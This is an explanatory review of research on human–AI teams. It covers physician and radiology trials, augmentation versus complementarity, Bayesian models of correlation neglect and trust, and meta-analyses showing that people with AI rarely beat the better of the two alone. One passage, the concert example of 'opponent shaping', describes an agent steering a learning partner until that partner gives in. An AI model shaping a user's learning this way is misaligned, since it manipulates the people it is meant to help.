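# Designing AI that helps people learn and decide, and how this differs from maximising the AI's own accuracy

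## What does it mean to optimise an AI for the person who uses it?

Optimising an AI system means choosing a measure of success and adjusting the system to score as well as possible on it. The measure usually covers only the system's own performance, such as the share of scans it labels correctly or games it wins. But many of these systems advise or assist people, who decide for themselves what to do with the output. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction, economics and cooperative AI (the study of how AI can help people and machines work together) have argued that the measure should then include how good people's decisions are with the AI's help and how capable they are without it.

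### Four quantities

A trial with doctors shows that "performance" can refer to many things. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. For each case, the physician listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose one and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI was GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. A long prompt told it to analyse each case independently and then set out where its analysis agreed with the physician's and where it differed, but the physician made the final decision.

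In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians using ordinary reference works scored 75%, which is the person's accuracy alone. GPT-4 by itself scored 87% on average, which is its standalone accuracy. Physicians with the AI scored 85% if its analysis came before their own and 82% if it came after. These two figures are team performance, which is the quality of the final result when a person works with the AI, including drawbacks such as time spent where researchers count them. The study did not measure unaided performance, which is how well the same physicians would do later without the AI.

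Unaided performance needs to be measured separately because it can get worse while other measures improve. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors' detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Testing the doctors only with the AI switched on could not have revealed this drop. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the difference.

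An AI's standalone accuracy does not determine how well people perform with it. An earlier trial used the same cases and scoring as Everett and colleagues' trial, and the AI alone did about equally well in both (a median of 92% in the earlier trial and 89.5% in the later one). But physicians in the earlier trial used the model in its ordinary form and showed no significant gain. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their collaborative design. That is plausible, but nobody randomised physicians between the two designs, and 32% of participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the later trial.

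*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports all four quantities from one experiment, in which 336 medical students judged whether the nodules on 30 lung scans were cancerous. Half the students had first taken a lesson that included an AI's annotations of example scans, and half of each group had the AI's help during the test. The AI alone was right on 85% of the scans. Students with neither kind of help were right on about 68%, those who had only learned from the AI's annotations on about 71%, those who only had its help during the test on about 75%, and those who had both on 81%. The lesson lasted 25 minutes, so the 71% is evidence about learning but little evidence about how years of working with an AI affect a skill.

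### Augmentation, impairment and complementarity

Three terms describe how a team compares with its members. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, report results from an experiment that used the same interface, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
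| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone, as in both rows. Impairment means that the person does worse with the AI than alone, as would have happened if the review readers' accuracy had dropped to 50% with the AI. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that the person with the AI does better than either alone. Only the bird task shows complementarity. For the hotel reviews, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it, so it would have been the better choice if only accuracy mattered.

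The right standard depends on whether the AI could be left to do the job alone. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, augmentation (the person does better with the AI than without it) is a reasonable goal. Elsewhere, the main reason to use both a person and an AI is complementarity (the two together do better than either alone), but studies find it less often. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found augmentation on average but no complementarity.

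Whether AI help counts as augmentation or impairment can also depend on the measure. In the lung-scan experiment, students who had the AI only during the test were more accurate overall than those with no AI. But they caught fewer of the cancers, about 71% against 79%, which would matter more to a patient with a tumour than overall accuracy.

### The forms that help takes

Most of the research concerns advice. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The person controls the decision, and the designer controls what the person sees: the recommendation, any statement of confidence or explanation, and the moment it appears. For a yes-or-no question, the team's accuracy breaks down exactly:

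team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(person follows it when right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person overrides it when wrong)

The students who had the AI only during the test followed it on 77% of the scans it got right and overrode it on 67% of those it got wrong. Because the AI was right 85% of the time, they scored about 75% (0.85 × 0.77 + 0.15 × 0.67). Ordinary training improves only the AI's accuracy, but a designer who wants to improve the team's score can also try to increase how often the person follows correct advice and overrides wrong advice.

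The designer can choose where the AI should be accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, point out that the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. They study a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or makes the effort to work the case out afresh. If the person will redo the uncertain cases anyway, the AI's errors on those cases do no harm, and it may be worth accepting more of them in exchange for reliable answers elsewhere. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formally defines the value of an AI assistant as what it adds to the person's own information, which can be close to nothing for an expert even when the AI is accurate.

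An AI can also help by dividing the work with the person. A rule assigns each case, or each step of a case, to the person or the machine. When the machine passes a case on instead of answering it, researchers call this deferral. The person controls only what reaches them, while the designer can optimise both the rule and the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps. In *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026), the computer scientist Aarti Singh gives the example of cancer screening, where a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. The AI might flag scans on which the radiologist may have missed something, instead of replacing the radiologist as first reader. Few researchers had tested such arrangements by 2024. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues fixed a division of sub-tasks in advance. In their 2026 update, they found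 better team results where the person and AI split the work, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain this.

Sometimes the AI acts alongside the person, and nobody approves its moves. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. The person controls their own character, and the designer can optimise the AI's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximise the joint score. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents built to play with that model. The pattern held with real people, though less strongly. Everyone knows the goal in Overcooked, but when only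 the person knows it at the start, researchers use assistance games, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that the assistant has to work out.

When an AI teaches, the person later performs without it, so the designer can optimise the examples, their order and the feedback to improve that unaided performance. This is difficult in practice because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes, a teacher can be judged only after the student has learned, so the training signal comes late. Teaching can also help people use an AI's advice. Among the students who had the AI during the test, those who had trained on its annotations rejected its correct advice less often (16% of the time against 23%) and still rejected about two-thirds of its wrong advice. This suggested to He and colleagues that the students had learned to judge the advice, since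 familiarity alone should have made them accept more of the AI's mistakes too.

### A fixed person or one who learns

Whatever the form of help, a designer has to assume something about how the person will behave. This assumption is the human model. The simplest is that behaviour does not change, in which case the person becomes part of the environment, like the weather. Suppose that in situation *s* the person takes action *h* with probability π(*h* | *s*). An AI that takes action *a* then faces a world in which the chance of ending up in situation *s′* is

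P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ over *h* of π(*h* | *s*) × T(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *h*)

where T describes how the world responds to both actions together. Once the sum is done, the person has turned into a set of odds, and a standard learning algorithm can do the rest. The person whom Bansal and colleagues assume is equally accurate on every case, believes the AI's stated confidence, and accepts a recommendation whenever that pays better on average. Later work loosens this somewhat. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), partners differ in style and skill, and the AI has to infer from their moves what sort of partner it has, but each partner's policy stays fixed for the length of an episode.

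Real users change as they work with an AI. They learn where it tends to fail, and they may gain skills from it or let their own decline. The probabilities π then depend on what the AI has done so far, which makes the problem harder. Data on how people respond to one system may no longer describe them once the designer alters it. Effects on skill take weeks or years to show. Someone also has to decide how much worse a result to accept today so that the person is more capable next year, and measuring accuracy can't settle that.

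A system optimised against a learner can also gain by influencing what that person learns. *Cooperative Agents*, a page from an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. If the Bach lover learns purely by trial and error, the other can choose Stravinsky every time. The Bach lover is never rewarded for choosing Bach, and learns to give in. Influencing another's learning in this way is called opponent shaping. A good teacher also plans around what the student will learn, so the mathematics alone does not separate teaching from manipulation.

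Much of the research treats the person as fixed. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that neither side adapted in 23 of them. The person and the AI adapted to each other in only 7, and 11 looked beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these counts can't be read as proportions for the whole field. But because they were looking for work relevant to adaptation, adaptation is probably rarer in the rest of the field.

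*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments, most of which gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. When people received both AI explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two. These associations across studies do not prove that feedback was the cause. If it was the cause, one-off experiments understate what people can achieve with AI.

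### Where the idea came from

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made the best-known case for building AI around cooperation. Many of the celebrated results in multi-agent AI had come from two-player games, such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These games are mathematically convenient because an optimal strategy comes with a worst-case guarantee. But they leave the players nothing to cooperate on, and Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare in the real world. They wanted more work on what cooperation requires, including common ground, the shared background knowledge that each party needs to interpret the other's messages.

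In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary subtitled "machines must learn to find common ground". They held that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

An assistant with a single user is peripheral to this agenda. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and their own machine "vertical", because the person's wishes take priority. They see cooperative AI as mainly about the "horizontal" problem of several parties whose interests partly conflict, which makes bargaining and trust difficult. The agenda therefore provided more of an argument against training AI only to win than a method for building assistants. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-authored the commentary, the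 paper with the tennis comparison and the trial with physicians.

In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call for AI "thought partners", systems that work with a person on thinking tasks such as planning, learning, debating or making sense of data. Such a partner should understand the user's goals, false beliefs and limits, and the user should be able to understand the partner. Both should work from a shared and accurate picture of the world.

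Collins and colleagues doubt that these properties will reliably appear if developers simply train larger language models on more human text and feedback. They propose building in explicit models of the user and the world and updating them by Bayesian inference, which shifts belief towards the hypotheses that best explain the evidence. One of their examples is WatChat, which explains surprising behaviour in computer programs. It infers which mistaken belief would have led the programmer to expect a different result, then generates an explanation that corrects that belief.

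One can accept this description of a good partner without accepting the proposed way to build one. Everett and colleagues raised physicians' scores with only a written instruction to GPT-4, so augmentation does not require an explicit model of the user. However, their physicians did not outperform GPT-4 alone, and the trial leaves open whether such a model would help a team do better than either member alone.

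## Why can accurate advice fail to improve a decision?

In the earlier of the two physician trials, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better, although the AI scored well on its own. The AI may have offered little that the physicians did not already know, or it may have offered something useful that they failed to use. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the AI's own score. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Saurabh Amin and five co-authors at MIT and Northwestern University give each explanation its own term in an equation.

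### What the advice adds

The framework starts with something the person does not know, *Y*, such as whether a patient has a disease. The person has some information about it, *H*, and the AI supplies a signal, *A*. The person then makes a decision and incurs a loss, a number for how bad that decision was given the truth. The value of any signal *S* is the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly:

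v(*S*) = (lowest expected loss without *S*) − (lowest expected loss with *S*)

So v(*A*) is what the AI's output is worth to someone who has nothing else to go on. Benchmarks track this quantity: when a new model does better on a fixed test, v(*A*) for that task has probably gone up. But a person who receives advice already has *H*. For them, what counts is the marginal value of the AI's information,

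v(*A* | *H*) = v(*A*, *H*) − v(*H*)

where v(*A*, *H*) is the value of having both.

The marginal value can be far smaller than the standalone value, as when an AI summarises an X-ray that a specialist has already read.

It can also be far larger. Suppose that 0.1% of people have a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. In a population of a million, 1,000 people are ill. The AI flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a person with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If treatment makes sense only when the chance of illness is above 50%, a single flag never changes the decision, and neither party's information has any value alone. Suppose also that the two parties draw on different evidence, so that their mistakes are independent. Both will then flag 490 of the ill people and about 100 of the healthy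 ones, so a person with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill, which is enough to treat.

Amin and co-authors prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI can help a particular person, unless you also know what information that person already has.

The 83.1% figure holds only if the two flags are independent. If the doctor and the AI had both looked only at the same blood test, the second flag would add no information, and the chance of illness would still be 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the flags were independent would put the chance at 83.1% and treat a patient who is probably healthy.

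### What misuse costs

Advice cannot have a negative marginal value, because a person who uses it perfectly can always ignore it. To explain how people end up worse off with an AI, the framework needs a second term:

gain from assistance = v(*A* | *H*) − penalty for misuse

The gain is the person's expected loss when deciding alone minus their expected loss with the AI. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from the best decisions anyone could make with both sources. The equation holds for squared error because the expected error of any estimate equals the expected error of the best estimate plus the average squared gap between the two. It also holds for the other Bregman losses, a family that includes a standard penalty for probability forecasts. It does not hold for plain accuracy, where an answer is just right or wrong.

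The baseline is a person working alone who makes the best possible use of their own information. But a real doctor may misread her own evidence, and if the AI corrects that, her gain is larger than the equation implies.

Misuse could take many forms, such as inattention or excessive trust. Amin and co-authors work out the consequences of one form, correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The doctor with two flags from one blood test made this mistake. Amine Bennouna, one of the co-authors, compares it to an echo chamber in Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. There is some field evidence, including work with radiologists, that people make this mistake with AI, and a researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists it among the biases found in their studies.

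### A model of shared evidence

Whether double-counting outweighs the benefit of advice depends on how much evidence the two parties share. For example, a valuer might be estimating the price, *Y*, of a house. Before seeing any evidence, the valuer expects a price of μ0, with precision τ0. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty.

The world contains many equally informative cues, such as recent sales nearby or the state of the roof. Each cue equals the true price plus an independent, normally distributed error. The valuer averages the cues they have, which gives *H*, and the AI averages its own, which gives *A*. The precisions of these averages, τH and τA, are proportional to the number of cues behind them. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

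λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has) = Cov(*H*, *A* | *Y*) / Var(*H* | *Y*)

A valuer who neglects correlation believes that *H* and *A* are independent once *Y* is fixed. They therefore weight each source by its full precision:

estimate = (τ0μ0 + τH*H* + τA*A*) / T, where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The expected squared error of this estimate takes only a few steps to work out. The errors in the prior, in *H* and in *A* have variances 1/τ0, 1/τH and 1/τA. Multiplying each by the square of its weight and adding them up gives (τ0 + τH + τA)/T², or 1/T. If the sources really were independent, that would be the whole loss. But the errors in *H* and *A* have a covariance of λ/τH, because some of the cues are the same. This adds 2 × τH × τA × (λ/τH) = 2λτA to the numerator, so the loss is

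(T + 2λτA) / T²

The valuer alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone has 1/(τ0 + τA).

Suppose τ0 = 1, τH = 4 and λ = 0.8, so the valuer already has four-fifths of the AI's evidence. With an AI of precision 1, T is 6 and the assisted loss is (6 + 1.6)/36 = 0.211. The table gives the results for this AI and two better ones. Lower losses are better.

| AI's precision (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Marginal value of the AI | Penalty for misuse |
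|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.033 | 0.013 |

The marginal value is the precision of what is left of *A* after subtracting the shared part. It equals (1 − λ)²/(1/τA − λ²/τH), and someone who used the advice perfectly would add this to their own precision.

With the weakest AI, the valuer does worse than with no AI (impairment). The AI's new information reduces the error by only 0.002, while counting the shared cues twice increases it by 0.013. With an AI as good as the valuer, the two together do better than either alone (complementarity). With the strongest AI, advice reduces the valuer's error from 0.200 to 0.180, but the AI alone reaches 0.167, so the valuer would do better to hand over the job. Amin and co-authors call this regime automation.

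The last row is a special case because an AI with an overlap of 0.8 and a precision of 5 has every cue that the valuer has (0.8 × 5 = 4), so adding the valuer's evidence could not improve on it. An AI of precision 4.5 is a more useful example because the valuer has a few cues that it lacks. Combining the two perfectly would reduce the loss to 0.177, compared with 0.182 for the AI alone and 0.185 for the valuer who double-counts. Here, the AI alone does better than the valuer only because the valuer misuses the advice.

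### Where the regimes begin and end

If overlap is below one half, advice from any AI, however weak, improves the person's estimate. Above one half, the AI helps only if

τA > (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1)

In the example, the threshold is 5 × 0.6 = 3. It rises with the person's own precision, so an expert needs a better AI than a novice does for the advice to help. Below the threshold, making the AI more accurate can do harm. The valuer's loss rises until the AI's precision reaches about 1.15, then falls. It rises at first because each improvement gives the valuer more evidence to count twice.

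At the other end, the AI alone starts to outperform the valuer and AI together when its precision reaches about 4.36, so complementarity exists only between 3 and 4.36. More overlap narrows this range from both ends, and the range disappears when overlap reaches 1/2 + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)), which is 0.9 here. Beyond that point, showing the person the AI's advice is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

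These results depend heavily on how the valuer is assumed to behave. If the valuer weighted the sources correctly, the impairment regime would disappear, and the AI alone could at best equal both sources together. The valuer in the model knows exactly how precise both sources are, yet ignores their overlap completely and never learns from mistakes. Real people may notice some of the overlap, and they may also misjudge the AI's quality, which the model rules out.

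The model also assumes that the AI gives a single number without reasons. Even a perfect user cannot fully separate the new cues from the old ones once the AI has averaged them. With the weakest AI in the table, a perfect user who sees only the AI's average has a loss of 0.198, compared with 0.192 if the AI reported its new cues separately. Separate reporting would also eliminate double-counting. Amin and co-authors therefore suggest interfaces that separate new information from redundant information, and training the AI to predict what people miss. The model leaves out the time it takes to read advice, which would make a weak AI even less useful.

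Finally, the thresholds apply when the AI improves but overlap stays the same. The paper justifies this by assuming that a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool. If a person has 60% of the cues in that pool, they will already have about 60% of any large random draw. Under that assumption, a larger model is more accurate, but the person already has about the same share of its cues. Overlap could change if the AI were given a new kind of sensor or a new set of records, which would change the pool, or if the person spent their time looking at different things.

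### Adding trust

The same six researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in a follow-up paper. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study yes-or-no decisions and describe each worker with two numbers. Awareness is the fraction of the true overlap that the worker perceives, from 0 (complete correlation neglect) to 1. Trust multiplies the weight that the worker gives to the AI's evidence, and a trust of 1 means no discount. The model measures evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. A worker with no awareness simply adds up

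(own log-odds) + trust × (AI's log-odds)

and answers yes if the total is positive.

When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, an AI can make this worker's decisions worse only if overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. The cutoff is 0.5 at full trust, as in the earlier model, and rises to 0.75 when trust falls to 0.5. Lower trust protects people who double-count because they give less weight to the evidence they are counting a second time. Capability here means the strength of the evidence behind an answer. With an overlap of 0.9, an AI needs 80% of the worker's capability to help if the worker trusts it fully, and 60% if trust is 0.5.

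But distrust also wastes good advice. With an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone outperforms a fully trusting worker once it has 1.62 times the worker's capability, but it outperforms the half-trusting worker at only 1.41 times. For someone who neglects overlap, it can be wrong to aim for trust that exactly matches the AI's accuracy, as designers often do.

Kong and colleagues also split the worker's shortfall in accuracy, compared with perfect use of both sources, into two parts. The cost of correlation neglect is the shortfall that would remain if trust were 1. The cost of undertrust is the accuracy the worker would gain by raising trust to 1. The two add up to the total by definition, so the split describes the shortfall but makes no prediction. When the AI is weaker than the worker, the cost of undertrust can be negative, which means that distrust improves the worker's accuracy.

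They then fitted the model to ChatBench, a public dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and gave a confidence level, then consulted an AI and answered again. Each worker was randomly assigned either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

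Workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o's recommendations were right 88.4% of the time, so these workers would have done better to copy it every time. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% against Llama's 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the model's terms, GPT-4o falls in the automation regime and Llama on the border between automation and complementarity. Workers seem to have treated the two AIs alike. About 93% of the difference in benefit between the AIs came from how often each was right, particularly when the worker was wrong, though that estimate is very uncertain.

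The estimate of trust was 0.285, which would mean that workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved, but I would not take that number literally.

Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its success rate over up to 50 attempts at the same question, but the workers never saw that record. In about 62% of cases the AI was right every time or wrong every time, which they treated as near-certainty. A sensible worker who saw only one answer would give it less weight, so some of the apparent distrust may come from missing information.

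Kong and colleagues simulated replacing workers' choices with a rule that picked the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, while real workers did so 70% of the time. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, which the rule could not do.

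The data are much less informative about correlation neglect. One method put awareness at 0.315 and another at 1, the highest possible value. The more direct method, which Kong and colleagues prefer, puts overlap with the workers at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while the other reverses the order, with 0.48 and 0.37. On the direct measure, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning, which fits the idea that it depends on the subject. But with trust at 0.285, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds about 0.86. Every estimate is far below that, so ChatBench could not have shown whether double-counting makes people worse off.

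### Correlated errors

The overlap between the cues a doctor uses and those the AI uses is hard to observe, because nobody can list all the doctor's cues. Checking whether the two make mistakes on the same cases is easier. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to derive the limits of complementarity from this error correlation, which is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when they always coincide.

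They consider rules that combine the two parties' answers and confidence levels, but not discussions that might produce a new answer. Their central claim is that such a rule can beat both parties only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance on a yes-or-no question, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. With *K* possible answers, the threshold is divided by √(*K* − 1), so 0.75 for two options becomes about 0.19 for sixteen. In image-classification data, they report an average gain of 4.2 points for pairs below the threshold and 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, for pairs above it.

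Complementarity is possible above the threshold, contrary to the claim that it is impossible there. Suppose two equally accurate parties each observe the truth plus normal noise of the same size, and the correlation between their noise is *r*. Averaging their evidence multiplies the noise variance by (1 + *r*)/2. Even at *r* = 0.9 this is 0.95, so the average is slightly more accurate than either party, and the advantage disappears only at *r* = 1. In the model that Guo and colleagues use, confidence levels show how strong each party's evidence is, so their theorem covers averaging.

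The paper's formula also has a narrow range. For two parties who are each 80% accurate, it gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper also reports 4,000 human–AI pairs from 145 people and 20 models, which can form at most 2,900. Only the direction of the effect still holds. Other things being equal, parties who make the same mistakes have less to gain from each other.

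A higher correlation between a person's errors and an AI's can even accompany better decisions when the AIs being compared differ in other ways. In the house-price example, this correlation is λ√(τA/τH), which is 0.4 for the weakest AI, which made the valuer less accurate, and 0.8 for the AI that produced complementarity. The better AI's errors were more similar to the valuer's, but it also added enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting.

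Error correlation matters differently when people do not know how accurate the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) imagine a scientist deciding how far to rely on a language model's forecasts of experiments. The scientist can easily collect hundreds of forecasts and compare them with their own, but finding out which are right means running the experiments, which is expensive. So the scientist knows how often the model agrees with them but not how accurate it is.

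If the scientist did know, any information in the model's forecasts that was not redundant would be useful, however correlated the errors. Without that knowledge, the scientist might want a way of using the forecasts that does no harm in any of the situations they consider possible, and helps in at least some. In a model with normally distributed errors and squared loss, Byun and Wilder prove that a rule which gives the AI's forecast positive weight can offer this guarantee exactly when

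γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the scientist considers possible, and γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any positive δ satisfies the condition. If they are positively correlated, the condition is harder to meet, especially for experts. δ must be more than twice γ when half the variance in the scientist's forecasts is error, and more than ten times γ when a tenth is.

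Accurate advice can also fail to help a person who has no biases. Even someone who reasons perfectly may have no safe way to use an AI whose quality they cannot check. Safe here means guaranteed not to do worse, which is a strict standard, and someone willing to accept some risk of doing worse could use the advice more freely.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on real forecasting and social-science questions, which makes it harder for users to benefit from the models' advice. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest that developers instead train and evaluate models directly on how much they add to what people already know.

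## Do people with AI outperform the better of the two alone?

A person advised by an AI can perform worse than they would alone, better than they would alone but worse than the AI, or better than either would alone. The models in the last section allow all three outcomes. To find out how often each occurs, researchers need experiments that test the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

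### The picture in 2024

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and pooled 106 experiments from the 74 that qualified, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI. This requirement excluded many studies of generative AI, because researchers often leave out the AI-alone test. It also excluded tasks that people cannot do without AI, or that AI cannot do without people.

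Because the papers used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average member of one group outscores about 74% of the other group. The researchers calculated g twice for each of 370 results, comparing the person and AI together with the person alone (augmentation) and with either the person or the AI, whichever scored higher alone (complementarity).

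| Person with AI compared with | Results included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two | Person stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
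| The better of the two | AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. The 0.64 is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which the AI helps are more likely to be published, and they did not correct for this. They found no such signs for complementarity. The −0.23 may be slightly too low, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have been raised by chance.

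Results varied widely around these averages, partly according to the type of task. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, people produced open-ended work such as text or images. MIT Sloan (2024) said that human–AI teams "showed much potential" in creative work. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero.

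The result depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the two together tended to outperform either alone, but when the AI was better, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A simpler reason also follows from the formula for team accuracy on yes-or-no questions. To beat the AI, a person has to override more of its wrong answers than its correct ones. Suppose they override 5% of the correct answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, they break even by overriding about 12% of its wrong answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they have to override 45% of them, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to override by mistake.

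Nearly all these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. But the 2026 update on generative AI had the same overall result, so the age of the systems is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues suspected that the experiments were partly to blame. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026), they re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what participants in each had a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice and never found out which answers were right, so they had little basis for working out when the AI tended to be wrong.

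Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, nearly always by showing the right answer after each case. These papers supplied 98 of the 370 results. Berger and colleagues estimated complementarity separately for results with and without feedback, using a method that accounts for publication bias. Without feedback, g was −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, it was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). They estimated the difference at 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69).

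The contrast between results with and without feedback was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, g was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), while with explanations alone it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Only the estimate for explanations alone is clearly different from zero, so the evidence that explanations without feedback go with poor results is stronger than the evidence that explanations with feedback lead people with AI to outperform the better of the two alone.

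One possible reason is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. Later experiments test more directly how explanations affect people's reliance on advice.

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the experiments with feedback also differ from those without it in other ways. Feedback is easiest to provide when a task has a quick and certain answer, and people may work better with AI on such tasks even without feedback. Researchers who provided feedback might also have tended to choose an AI no better than their participants, which would itself make people with AI more likely to outperform the better of the two alone.

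Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding to their analysis, alongside feedback, each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 models, which is reassuring, but the check cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The 24 results that combine feedback with explanations also come from just four papers, so an unusual choice of task in one of them could change the estimate considerably.

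Data that follow the same people through an experiment avoid some of these problems. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded every answer in order. In these, people came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had information that could reveal its quality. Most papers reported only an average over all cases, including the early ones, which would hide this kind of improvement.

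Feedback may also be hard to provide outside the laboratory. Herzog points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot could tailor explanations to each user, but that its answers may be wrong and so cannot serve as independent feedback. People still need another way to find out what was correct.

### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

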